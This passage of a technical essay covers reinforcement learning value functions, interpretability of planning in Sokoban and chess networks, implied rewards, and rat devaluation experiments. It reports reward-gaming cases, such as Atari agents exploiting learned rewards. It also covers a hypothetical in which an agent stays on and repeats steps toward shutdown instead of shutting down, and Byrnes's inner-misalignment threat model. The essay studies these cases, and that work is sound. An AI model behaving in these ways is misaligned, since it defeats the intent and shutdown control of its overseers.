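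| Estimated K | Error in the estimate | True cost of acting on it | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% too high | 1.625x² | 0.4% |
| 1 | 38% too low | 1.667x² | 3.0% |
| 5 | 209% too high | 1.743x² | 7.7% |
| 0 | 100% too low | infinite | infinite |

In the last row, the agent expects no future cost, so it never moves and incurs a cost of x² at every step. Its estimate lies outside the region where Newton's method converges. Looking two steps ahead fixes this, because the extra step first raises the estimate from 0 to 1, which gives the same result as in the second row. In general, longer lookahead enlarges the region in which the method works.

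In *Dynamic Programming Through the Lens of Semismooth Newton-Type Methods (Extended Version)*, Gargiani, Zanelli and colleagues (2022) prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, policy iteration is exactly a form of Newton's method, which helps explain its speed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that policy iteration typically takes 5 to 10 rounds, regardless of γ. Value iteration applies the Bellman equation repeatedly without solving for each policy's values. It needs about 44 rounds to reduce its error by a factor of 100 when γ is 0.9, and about 458 when γ is 0.99.

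Bertsekas concludes that the step taken while acting matters more than the training. His main evidence is that AlphaZero plays far better with search than its network does alone. But AlphaZero's search is long, and he attributes much of the gain to that length, so this is weak evidence about a single greedy choice. The Newton result also assumes that the agent can calculate the immediate reward and the next state correctly, which confines the errors to the estimate of V. DQN compares network outputs directly, with no separate calculation to correct them. If its Q-values are wrong, acting on them may not reduce the error quadratically, as a Newton step would.

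### Internal plans in Sokoban agents

So far the network has been a black box that returns scores. Sokoban is a good game for looking inside one. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a model-free agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which has no built-in search procedure. Its recurrent network carries information from one step to the next and runs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

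Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity, to predict for each square the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which it would next push a box off. Each probe used only the activity at the square's corresponding position in the network, but did far better than similar classifiers given the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

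These plans improved when the agent had more time. Bush and colleagues made it wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate over those rounds. The planned routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and some changed after running into an obstacle. These changes suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but this evidence comes from inspecting examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the plans exist.

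To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long one as planned. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent solved the level by walking the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, and by pushing a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of cases.

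*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains much of the mechanism in another DRC network. The network has 59 *path channels*, grids of internal activity in which a high value on a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. The reduction was 10.5% when the same was done to the 37 other channels, and 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

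Some of the network's weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards or backwards. When a path hits a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases its last few squares, so that another path can emerge. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to help the agent solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which kept the longer plans stable.

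When two paths compete for a square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the strongest remains, which approximates an argmax. Taufeeque and colleagues compare path-channel activity to a Q-function, so this network appears to contain a small greedy step. The comparison is loose, because the activity doesn't reflect the per-step reward of −0.1. The agent prefers short routes because they connect to the target sooner and suppress the longer ones.

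Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer. Their slides on the work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, define search as considering many plans and picking the best according to an evaluation criterion. The network does select among competing paths, but its criterion is partly a race between them. It is debatable whether this meets the 2019 definition's requirement of an explicitly represented objective.

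### Look-ahead inside chess networks

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines tree search with a neural network. The network can also play without search by choosing the move it gives the highest probability. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. A simple probe of the network's internal activity could predict the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy.

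Jenner and colleagues then replaced the network's activity on single squares with activity from a slightly altered board. Replacing it on the square where the later move would land had an average effect comparable to lowering the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%, much more than replacing it on almost any other square. The network therefore uses information about a future move when it chooses the present one.

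The network doesn't always act on that information. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move each layer ranked highest and found many puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. These puzzles showed the same signs of look-ahead. The late layers tended to favour safe, quiet moves over sacrifices, and adjusting the network's activity to counter this bias recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

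Leela's network also has a value output, which predicts the result of the game. In 97.0% of the puzzles with a lost solution, this output was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A program that compared those two positions by value would nearly always have chosen correctly. But it would have to apply each move and run the network again, so the greedy step would contribute one move of lookahead.

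In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) break down a newer Leela network into small features, such as "this square is defended by an enemy rook", and trace which ones influence each candidate move. In one position, moving the queen to h7 is checkmate, but the network gave it a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture. When they copied the rook-defence feature onto h7, as if a rook protected that square, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. Removing White's own pawn from g2, which has no part in the checkmate, raised it to 91.7%.

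Across many positions, the sets of features that most influenced the top two moves overlapped by only about 7%. The overlap was 1.6% when the network was confident and 8.4% when the two moves were close. Lin and colleagues interpret this as parallel reasoning about the candidates. The pattern looks more like a greedy agent scoring each action separately than a tree search comparing lines of play. It may also be partly due to the network's design, since the network computes each move's score from the move's starting and ending squares.

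### Whether value networks search too

None of these agents is a greedy agent in the strict sense. The Sokoban and chess networks output a state value, but they choose moves from a separate output that rates the moves directly. Studies of value outputs have looked for a world model (knowledge of how the environment responds to actions), not for search.

| Study | Output under study | Finding |
|---|---|---|
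| Bush and colleagues | Actions | Internal plans that steer behaviour |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Actions | Path extension, backtracking and selection |
| Jenner and colleagues | Move probabilities | Use of a future move |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Mainly move probabilities | Late layers can override look-ahead |
| Lin and colleagues | Move probabilities | Largely separate pathways for candidate moves |
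| *Visualizing the World Model* | State values | Signs of an implicit world model |
| *Inverting the Bellman Equation* | Action values | A recoverable world model |

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) made small changes to a critic's input states and recorded how its predictions changed. In a game with diamonds to collect, the critic learned to distinguish a diamond that was merely present from one the agent could obtain, which usually required a tool such as a pickaxe.

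*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves the stronger result that, if an agent learns values for a sufficiently rich set of reward functions, its values, policies and rewards determine a unique and accurate model of its environment. The intuition comes from the Bellman equation, which relates the agent's values for a given state and action to the unknown probabilities of the possible next states. Each reward function gives another equation for the same probabilities, and enough independent equations determine them, but a single reward function usually gives too few.

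A world model in this sense still isn't search, because the information may be recoverable from the values even if the agent never uses it to compare possible futures. But the Sokoban and chess networks give some reason to suspect that a value output could draw on search. In both networks, the action and value outputs share most of the network, so the value output has access to the same internal plans as the action output. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that their agent's value output roughly counts the active squares in the path channels. If they are right, the predicted return partly measures a plan, and an agent that acted greedily on such predictions would depend on search even though its own loop did no searching.

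We can therefore safely call a greedy agent "search-free" when its values come from a table, as in the corridor. When they come from a Q-network, the term describes the loop that compares the scores, but we have to examine the network itself to know whether the term also fits the network.

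## What a learned value function encodes as a target

A Q-network outputs one number for each action, whether or not it searches internally, and the greedy step uses only these numbers. The network is trained only to predict return accurately, and return depends on several things besides the reward, so the numbers don't simply describe the agent's goal.

### Four ingredients in one number

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, writes the value of a state under a policy π as

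$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

The equation contains the reward R, the discount factor γ, the policy π that the agent follows, and the environment's dynamics T, which give the probability of each next state. The value function merges all four into one number per state, and Q does the same for each action. In the corridor, the value of moving right from cell 4 changes when any one of them changes:

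| Change to the corridor | Value of moving right from cell 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| Entering cell 7 earns 2 instead of 1 | 1.62 |
| Half of all moves to the right fail and leave the agent where it is | 0.61 |
| γ is 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 0.64 |
| The agent moves at random afterwards | 0.32 |

Different combinations of factors can produce the same value, so the number alone isn't enough to identify them. A value of 0.64 could mean that γ is 0.8, or that γ is 0.9 and the reward in cell 7 is only 0.79. Q-learning doesn't train a network to represent these factors separately, because the training error depends only on the overall value.

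### The implied reward

If we know the dynamics and the discount factor, and assume that the agent will act greedily, only the reward is missing and we can solve for it. Moving the future term of the Bellman optimality equation to the other side gives the *implied reward*:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

If the action ends the episode, the second term is zero.

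The greedy policy for any Q is optimal in a decision problem with the same environment and r_Q as the reward. We defined r_Q so that Q satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for this problem. With γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q is the problem's optimal action-value function, and acting greedily on it is optimal. The argument works for any table of numbers, however the agent acquired them and whether or not they predict anything.

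For the exact values of the corridor, the formula returns the reward used in training. Staying in cell 3 gives 0.656 − 0.9 × 0.729 = 0, and moving right from cell 6 gives 1.

The result is stranger for a critic that has learned the random walker's exact values, Qᵖ and Vᵖ. Since Qᵖ(s, a) is the expected reward plus γ times the average of Vᵖ(s′), the implied reward is

$$r_{Q^p}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^{p}(s',a') - V^{p}(s')\right]$$

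The second term is a penalty for entering states where the random walker forgoes a lot of return. It is 0.33 for entering cell 6, 0.19 for cell 5, and so on down to 0.01 for cell 1. Every value in this table is a correct prediction, and the greedy agent still walks straight to cell 7, but its implied reward contains six different penalties that were absent from the training reward.

The greedy agent is therefore always optimal for some reward function, even if we fill the table with dice rolls. We learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it maximizes something, but we can learn from how simple the implied reward is. For the exact corridor values, 17 of the reward's 18 entries are zero. For the random walker's values, the entries take seven different values, which depend only on the cell the agent enters. For the dice rolls, the entries are 18 unrelated numbers, which take as much space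 to write down as Q itself. The reward implied by a learned Q with errors can fall anywhere in this range.

The implied reward also depends on the assumed discount factor. Suppose an observer wrongly believes that γ is 0.8 and applies the formula to the exact corridor values. Entering cell 7 still earns 1, but every other action seems to earn a tenth of the next cell's value. The observer would conclude that the agent is rewarded for being near cell 7, although neither its values nor its behaviour has changed.

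### Reading rewards from Q in imitation learning

Researchers use the same formula to train agents when they have recordings of an expert but no reward function. *Imitation learning* copies the expert's behaviour directly, and *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that explains it. *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin) shows that the two problems are equivalent. The paper converts solutions of one into solutions of the other with the "inverse optimal Bellman operator", which turns action values into rewards without losing information.

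Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, apply a softer version of the idea. Their agent doesn't always take the best action, but chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). A smooth function replaces the maximum:

$$V_Q(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V_Q(s')\right]$$

A single Q determines both a policy and a reward, so IQ-Learn trains only Q. Many earlier methods trained a reward function and a policy against each other, which tends to be unstable. With one recorded demonstration, IQ-Learn taught a simulated humanoid robot to earn 5,227 points, close to the expert's 5,313. GAIL, an adversarial method, earned 233. *SequenceMatch* (2023) uses the same correspondence between Q and reward to train models that generate sequences step by step, as language models do.

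Garg and colleagues recovered rewards from Q that had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. This shows that a trained Q can contain a lot of recoverable information about reward. But they note that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so one can't simply reuse those rewards in another environment.

In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) splits IQ-Learn's training objective into a part that makes the agent choose as the expert does and a penalty on large implied rewards. Adding any function of the state to Q leaves the first part unchanged. Only the penalty favours one reward over another, and it favours small rewards whether or not the data support them. The match on Hopper is therefore partly due to a penalty that happened to suit the task.

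### Different rewards behind the same choices

The ambiguity affects greedy agents too. Add a number f(s) to the value of every action in state s, with a different number for each state if desired. The ranking of actions within each state stays the same, so every greedy choice does too. The implied reward changes:

$$r_{Q+f}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + f(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + f(s')\right] = r_Q(s,a) + f(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[f(s')\right]$$

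The extra reward cannot influence the agent, because it adds up to the same amount on every path. Over a whole run, the discounted sum is

$$\big(f(s_0) - \gamma f(s_1)\big) + \gamma\big(f(s_1) - \gamma f(s_2)\big) + \gamma^2\big(f(s_2) - \gamma f(s_3)\big) + \dots = f(s_0)$$

Each term cancels part of the next, and only the starting state's number remains. (If episodes end, f must be zero in the final state.)

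Designers use this technique, called *potential-based shaping*, to speed up learning by rewarding progress. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that such additions always preserve the optimal policy. It also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, the only other change guaranteed to do so is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant.

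Other bonuses can change which behavior is optimal. Suppose a designer of the corridor adds 0.3 for every step to the right and subtracts nothing for steps to the left. From cell 6, finishing is worth 1.3, but moving back and forth between cells 5 and 6 forever is worth 1.42, so the optimal agent never finishes. A potential-based bonus would subtract on each step left what it added for the step right, adjusted for the discount. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that lack this property.

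One harmless change is to set f(s) to minus the optimal value of each cell. The new action values are the optimal *advantages*, which measure how far each action falls short of the best one. Moving right scores 0 everywhere, while in cell 4 staying scores −0.081 and moving left scores −0.154. The implied reward equals these advantages, because the best action in the next state always scores 0. An agent with these values takes the same path as before, but its implied reward gives no reward for reaching cell 7 and only penalises delay. We cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether it seeks cell 7 or avoids penalties. The first description is simpler because it needs one number instead of separate penalties for each cell.

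Inverse reinforcement learning has the same kind of ambiguity. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy. Kang shows that, for agents that choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp Q, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping, so even unlimited data cannot distinguish between such functions. A purely greedy agent reveals even less, because we see only which action has the highest value, not by how much. Any change to Q that keeps the same highest-valued action in every state leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

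Outside information can remove the ambiguity for Kang's agents. Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in each state. In a classic model of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, and its reward reflects the known price of a new one. In the corridor, a shift f changes the reward for staying put by f(s) − 0.9 f(s), or 0.1 f(s). If we know that staying put earns 0 in every cell, this change must be zero, so f(s) must be zero in every cell.

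Knowing how training went doesn't always reveal whether a designer changed an agent's reward or its starting Q-values. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Q-values equal to the potential. Both make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. The choice of starting values can therefore have the same effect as a change to the reward.

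### When value is treated as reward

A value says how good a state is as a stage on the way to reward, and it is easy to mistake for a reward itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built a small example in which this mistake leads to the worst possible behaviour. It has three states and two actions, *move* and *stay*:

- In the *common* state, the reward is 0. Moving succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the instrumental state.
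- In the *instrumental* state, the reward is −1. Moving takes the agent to the terminal goal, and staying keeps it where it is.
- In the *terminal goal*, the reward is a large number M. Despite the name, the episode doesn't end there. The agent returns to the common state on the next step, whatever it does.

The aim is to maximize the long-run average reward per step. The best policy always moves, which puts the agent in the common state for most of the time and in each of the other two for a fraction ε/(1 + 2ε) of it. Its average reward is

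$$r_* = \frac{\varepsilon (M-1)}{1 + 2\varepsilon}$$

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, this comes to 1.12 per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Because there is no discounting, the value of a state here means the extra reward that the agent can expect from starting there, beyond what it would earn at the average rate. Under the best policy, the values satisfy

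$$\begin{aligned} V(\text{common}) &= 0 - r_* + \varepsilon V(\text{instrumental}) + (1-\varepsilon) V(\text{common}) \\ V(\text{instrumental}) &= -1 - r_* + V(\text{goal}) \\ V(\text{goal}) &= M - r_* + V(\text{common}) \end{aligned}$$

Only the differences matter, so we can set the value of the common state to 0.

| State | Reward | Value | Choice when collecting value as reward | Choice when moving to the highest value |
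|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | Move | Move |
| Instrumental | −1 | 16.76 | Stay | Move |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.88 | No effect | No effect |

Suppose a designer uses these values as a second agent's reward. Staying in the instrumental state gives a reward of 16.76 per step. Always moving gives only 2.10 per step on average, because after each visit to the goal the agent returns to the common state and waits there a long time. The second agent therefore stays in the instrumental state forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for every ε between 0 and 1 once M exceeds a modest threshold, about 1.08 for ε = 1/15.

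If the second agent's reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value, the agent gets stuck in this example once the value's weight reaches about 13%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed weight above zero has the same effect when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

An agent that uses the same values to choose its next state behaves differently. In the common state it moves, because moving gives it a chance of reaching a state with a higher value. In the instrumental state it moves because moving on has a value of 18.88 and staying has a value of 16.76. The second value equation guarantees this, since the goal's value exceeds the instrumental state's by 1 + r_*, which is positive whenever the best policy earns more than −1 per step. The agent therefore always moves and achieves the best possible average reward. This is ordinary greedy choice, because the reward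 in this example depends only on the current state and so doesn't affect the comparison between actions.

Both agents use the same value function V, and its values are correct. One climbs V, using the values only to choose where to go. The other accumulates V, so it receives a state's value again on every step it stays there. These are different objectives, and "maximizes value" could describe either.

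One can also reward an agent for increases in value without creating this problem. Gershman considers an agent whose reward at each step is the *prediction error*, the actual reward plus the discounted value estimate of the next state, minus the estimate for the current state. If the estimates V̂ stay fixed, the errors cancel in the same way as shaping rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big( R(s_t) + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t) \big)\right] = V^{\pi}(s_0) - \hat V(s_0)$$

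The agent cannot change the last term, so it does best by maximizing the original return. Staying in a state with a high estimate does not give the agent repeated reward for that estimate.

When the values are exactly optimal, these errors average to the optimal advantages. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024), who point out that using optimal advantages as rewards preserves the optimal policy. When Knox and colleagues used learned approximations instead, agents performed poorly on a set of episodic tasks, so the guarantee can fail in practice.

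A learned reward function can encode value without anyone intending it. In a common method of learning rewards from people, a program shows someone two short clips of behaviour, asks which is better, and fits a reward function on the assumption that people compare only the rewards within the clips. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. If both clips start in the same state and last one step, the reward in that starting state cancels out, and the person prefers the clip that ends in the more valuable state. The program fits this preference by assigning that state a higher reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of this kind linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

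They connect this to an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained Atari agents on learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Both cases resemble the three-state example, although the learned rewards had other faults. In Private Eye, for instance, the agent seemed to get credit for nearly catching the suspect.

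Marklund and colleagues expect problems in environments where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit but valuable, unrewarding states are easy to revisit. In one hypothetical case, a user wants an agent to shut down. If the agent's learned reward function rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent may get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, though, and they say real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

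### Predicting value and choosing actions

Information sufficient to predict value may be insufficient for choosing good actions, even when an agent uses values only to choose actions. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in agents with two levels. The upper level picks a subgoal and passes a compressed code for it to the lower level, which picks the movements. Designers often obtain the code by training a network to predict V from the current state and the goal, assuming that a code good enough for predicting value is good enough for acting.

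This can fail, for example, when an agent on a line of whole numbers can step up or down by one and must reach a goal g from its position s as quickly as possible. The optimal value depends only on the distance |s − g|, so a code containing only this distance predicts V perfectly. But the code is the same for a goal one step above and a goal one step below, so the lower level does not have enough information to choose the right direction.

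Hyeon and colleagues make this precise with *conditional mutual information*, written I(X; Y | Z), which measures how much Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Let S be the state, G the goal, C the code, A the optimal action and V the optimal value. The code is *value-sufficient* if I(V; G | S, C) = 0 and *action-sufficient* if I(A; G | S, C) = 0. In other words, a lower level that knows the state and an action-sufficient code would learn nothing useful about its next action from seeing the full goal. For a value-sufficient code, they prove that

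$$I(A;G \mid S,C) = I(A;G \mid S,V) - I(A;C \mid S,V)$$

The first term on the right measures how much the best action still varies among goals of equal value. The second measures how much of that variation the code captures. Training on value alone does not favor codes that capture any of it.

To check this without estimation errors, Hyeon and colleagues built a 4×4 grid with two cubes that an agent can pick up and place, small enough to compute every quantity exactly. Across the many codes they tested, success depended much more on preserving information about actions than about value. A code with only the optimal value did badly, while one with only the direction to the goal tended to work, even though it discards the distance needed to compute the value.

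They then trained codes for tasks in which a simulated robot arm rearranges cubes. Replacing the value-based code with one learned jointly with the lower-level policy raised the success rate from 16% to 41% with three cubes, and from 1% to 28% with four. In a version where the agent receives only images, the rate rose from 5% to 53%. Poor value estimates were probably not the main cause. The learned values rose steadily along optimal paths, and agents with value-based codes still did much worse when the experimenters supplied perfect subgoals. Agents that received the uncompressed subgoal also did poorly, succeeding only 23% of the time with three cubes, apparently because so much irrelevant detail was hard for the upper level to predict.

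These results concern V, which doesn't distinguish between actions. Q does, so a code from which one can recover the exact Q-value of every action also determines which action is best. On the number line, the distance to the goal isn't enough to recover these values, because the value of stepping up depends on whether the goal is above or below. Approximate Q-values may not determine the best action. In the corridor, a table that gave all three actions in each cell their average value would account for 81% of the variation in Q*, but would leave the greedy agent with a three-way tie at every step.

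## Whether a stored value represents an outcome

A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects the food, or because pressing has become a habit. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the rat wants the food. The same question arises for the corridor agent, whose value of 0.81 for moving right from cell 4 doesn't identify cell 7. Psychologists have a test to distinguish the two explanations in rats, and it also works on a table of Q-values.

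### The devaluation test

Drummond and Niv (2024) trace the question to two rival theories of learning. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn which outcome follows an action. If so, a rat should press a lever less when it no longer wants the food or when pressing no longer produces it. In Edward Thorndike's theory, reward strengthens a response to a situation, and the animal stores nothing about the outcome. A change in the outcome's value should then not immediately change the response.

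The usual test is *outcome devaluation*. The experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food, makes the food unwanted, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then returns the animal to the lever. Pressing produces no food in this last stage, because otherwise the animal could learn from experience that pressing now leads to something unpleasant.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats earned one by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. Later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite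 or the after-effects of illness would not explain the difference. The rats' pressing depended on which food the lever had produced.

### Devaluing the food in a Q-table

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) connects these experiments to reinforcement learning. A rat presses a lever, which delivers food to a tray called the magazine, then enters the magazine to eat. Suppose the food is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and there is no discounting. The table below compares the learned values with those a planner would calculate after the food's worth falls to 0.

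| Situation | Action | Stored Q | Planner's value after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No food yet | Press lever | 1 | 0 |
| No food yet | Enter magazine | 0 | 0 |
| Food delivered | Enter magazine | 1 | 0 |
| Food delivered | Press lever | 0 | 0 |

The planner predicts that pressing the lever leads to the food, which is now worth nothing, so pressing has no advantage. The greedy agent still presses because its stored value is 1 for pressing and 0 for the alternative. Tasting the spoiled food in another room wouldn't change the value of pressing, because Q-learning updates only the value of the action the agent has just taken.

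If pressing still produced the spoiled food, an agent with a learning rate of 1 would learn to value pressing less in two trials. The first would lower the value of entering the magazine, and the second would lower the value of pressing the lever as a result. In the actual test, the value of pressing falls because no food arrives, and it falls equally fast whether or not the food is spoiled. A Q-table therefore predicts no difference between the two groups in Adams and Dickinson's experiments.

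Extensively trained rats behave like the table. Daw and colleagues report that these rats keep pressing after devaluation, whereas moderately trained rats press less. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour *habitual* and the second *goal-directed*. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum prevents the habit from forming even with long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation.

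Daw and colleagues explain this with a model containing both a planner and a store of values learned by Q-learning. The model tracks how uncertain each one's estimates are and values an action using the less uncertain estimate. The planner makes better use of limited experience, because a single observation can change its estimates for every earlier action, but each step of its search adds some error. The stored values improve more slowly but involve no search, so after long training the model uses them for the lever press. It still uses the planner for entering the magazine, which is one step closer to the food.

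The model also predicts that a rat with two actions and two foods will remain goal-directed for longer, because it has less experience with each, and experiments have found this. But the model fits the results only qualitatively, and it assumes that error accumulates during search. The evidence about entering the magazine is also weaker than the evidence about pressing the lever.

### What the test can miss

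An animal can also fail the test because it does not yet know that the food has become unpleasant. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar water. Some pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the others did the reverse. Straight after drinking the sugar water, half of the rats received an injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late to create an aversion.

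The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats with the aversion performed the second action less than the other rats but the first just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight after drinking, and half tasted the sugar water again before the test. The rats that had tasted it again performed the first action less than the rest. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions far from the reward depend on a value that the animal has to learn by tasting the food again.

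This second tasting took place apart from the chain and the lever, so it couldn't have corrected a Q-table's value for the first action. The result still suggests, then, that the rats linked that action to the sugar water. Daw and colleagues instead propose that tasting reduces the planner's uncertainty about the food's value, so the planner takes control of behavior. They predict that animals whose stored-value system is disabled won't need to taste the food again.

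An agent that combines planning with stored values can also pass the test for one action and fail it for another, because the test detects an outcome only if it lies within the agent's planning horizon. Suppose the agent knows that the food is now worth 0, looks one step ahead, and uses stored state values beyond that. At the magazine, one step leads to the worthless food, so the agent stops. At the lever, one step leads only to the state "food delivered", whose stored value is still 1, so it presses.

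### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a learned dislike could reverse without new learning. A metal lever popped out of the wall of a rat's cage, accompanied by a sound, and a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. This happened regardless of what the rat did to the lever. The rats soon learned to turn away from the lever.

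After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's signals of salt deficiency, a condition these rats had never experienced. The next day the lever appeared without the salt water. The rats approached it the first time they saw it, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. They showed no more interest than before in a second lever, which signalled sugar water, and still ignored a third that signalled nothing.

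The lever became partly repellent again once the rats' salt levels had recovered, although they hadn't tasted the very salty water since the day of the test. A single stored value for the lever can't explain these reversals, because it would have been negative after training and would have risen only as the rats tasted salt in their new condition. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates how attractive a cue is from what the animal has learned about it and the animal's current bodily state. They accept that earlier training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for a lever to become attractive. Since the rats' behaviour never affected the salt, the experiment provides little evidence about whether they planned.

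Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, proposes a mechanism in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* (2024). In his model, part of the brain learns a value function from experience, and other parts learn to predict specific bodily events, such as the arrival of salt. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive these predictions, and one of these circuits in effect treats salt as good when the body lacks it. The lever therefore produces the same prediction of salt on both days, but the circuit responds differently.

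Byrnes contrasts this with an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. Byrnes suggests that timing may explain the difference. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, after eight seconds, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press the lever, walk to the magazine and open a flap. He thinks that predictions of bodily events fade quickly over such delays and interruptions, while learned values extend further back. He offers this as a hypothesis about the brain and doesn't try to refute rival theories.

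### Value functions as wants

Byrnes gives the value function a larger role in *My AGI threat model*, which describes how a future AI system could end up with the wrong goals. The system learns a model of the world, uses it to consider possible plans, and judges them with a learned value function. In his view, the value function describes what the agent wants. The reward occasionally changes those wants by updating the value function, but it doesn't choose the agent's plans. An agent trained this way need not want reward for its own sake, although it might come to.

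Byrnes therefore treats *inner misalignment* as a mismatch between the value function and the reward. *Outer misalignment* occurs when the reward fails to capture what the designer intended. The inner mismatch can arise because training covers only some situations, the update credits the wrong cause, or the agent's concepts change. Hubinger and colleagues located inner misalignment in the objective of a learned search process. Byrnes's version also covers agents whose designers built the search themselves.

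A commenter on the post objected that value and reward should differ, because value includes later rewards. If the reward is for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, since the agent will soon be at the bottom. The commenter proposed calling a value function aligned with a reward if it solves the Bellman equation for that reward and the agent's model of the world. Byrnes agreed that his wording had been careless and that he should have compared value with the expected sum of rewards.

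By this standard, the rat's Q-table was aligned until the food went bad. Its values still solve the Bellman equation for the food's old reward, so the implied reward for eating is still 1. An agent can therefore become misaligned without changing, and the greedy rule will keep using the outdated values until new experience corrects them.

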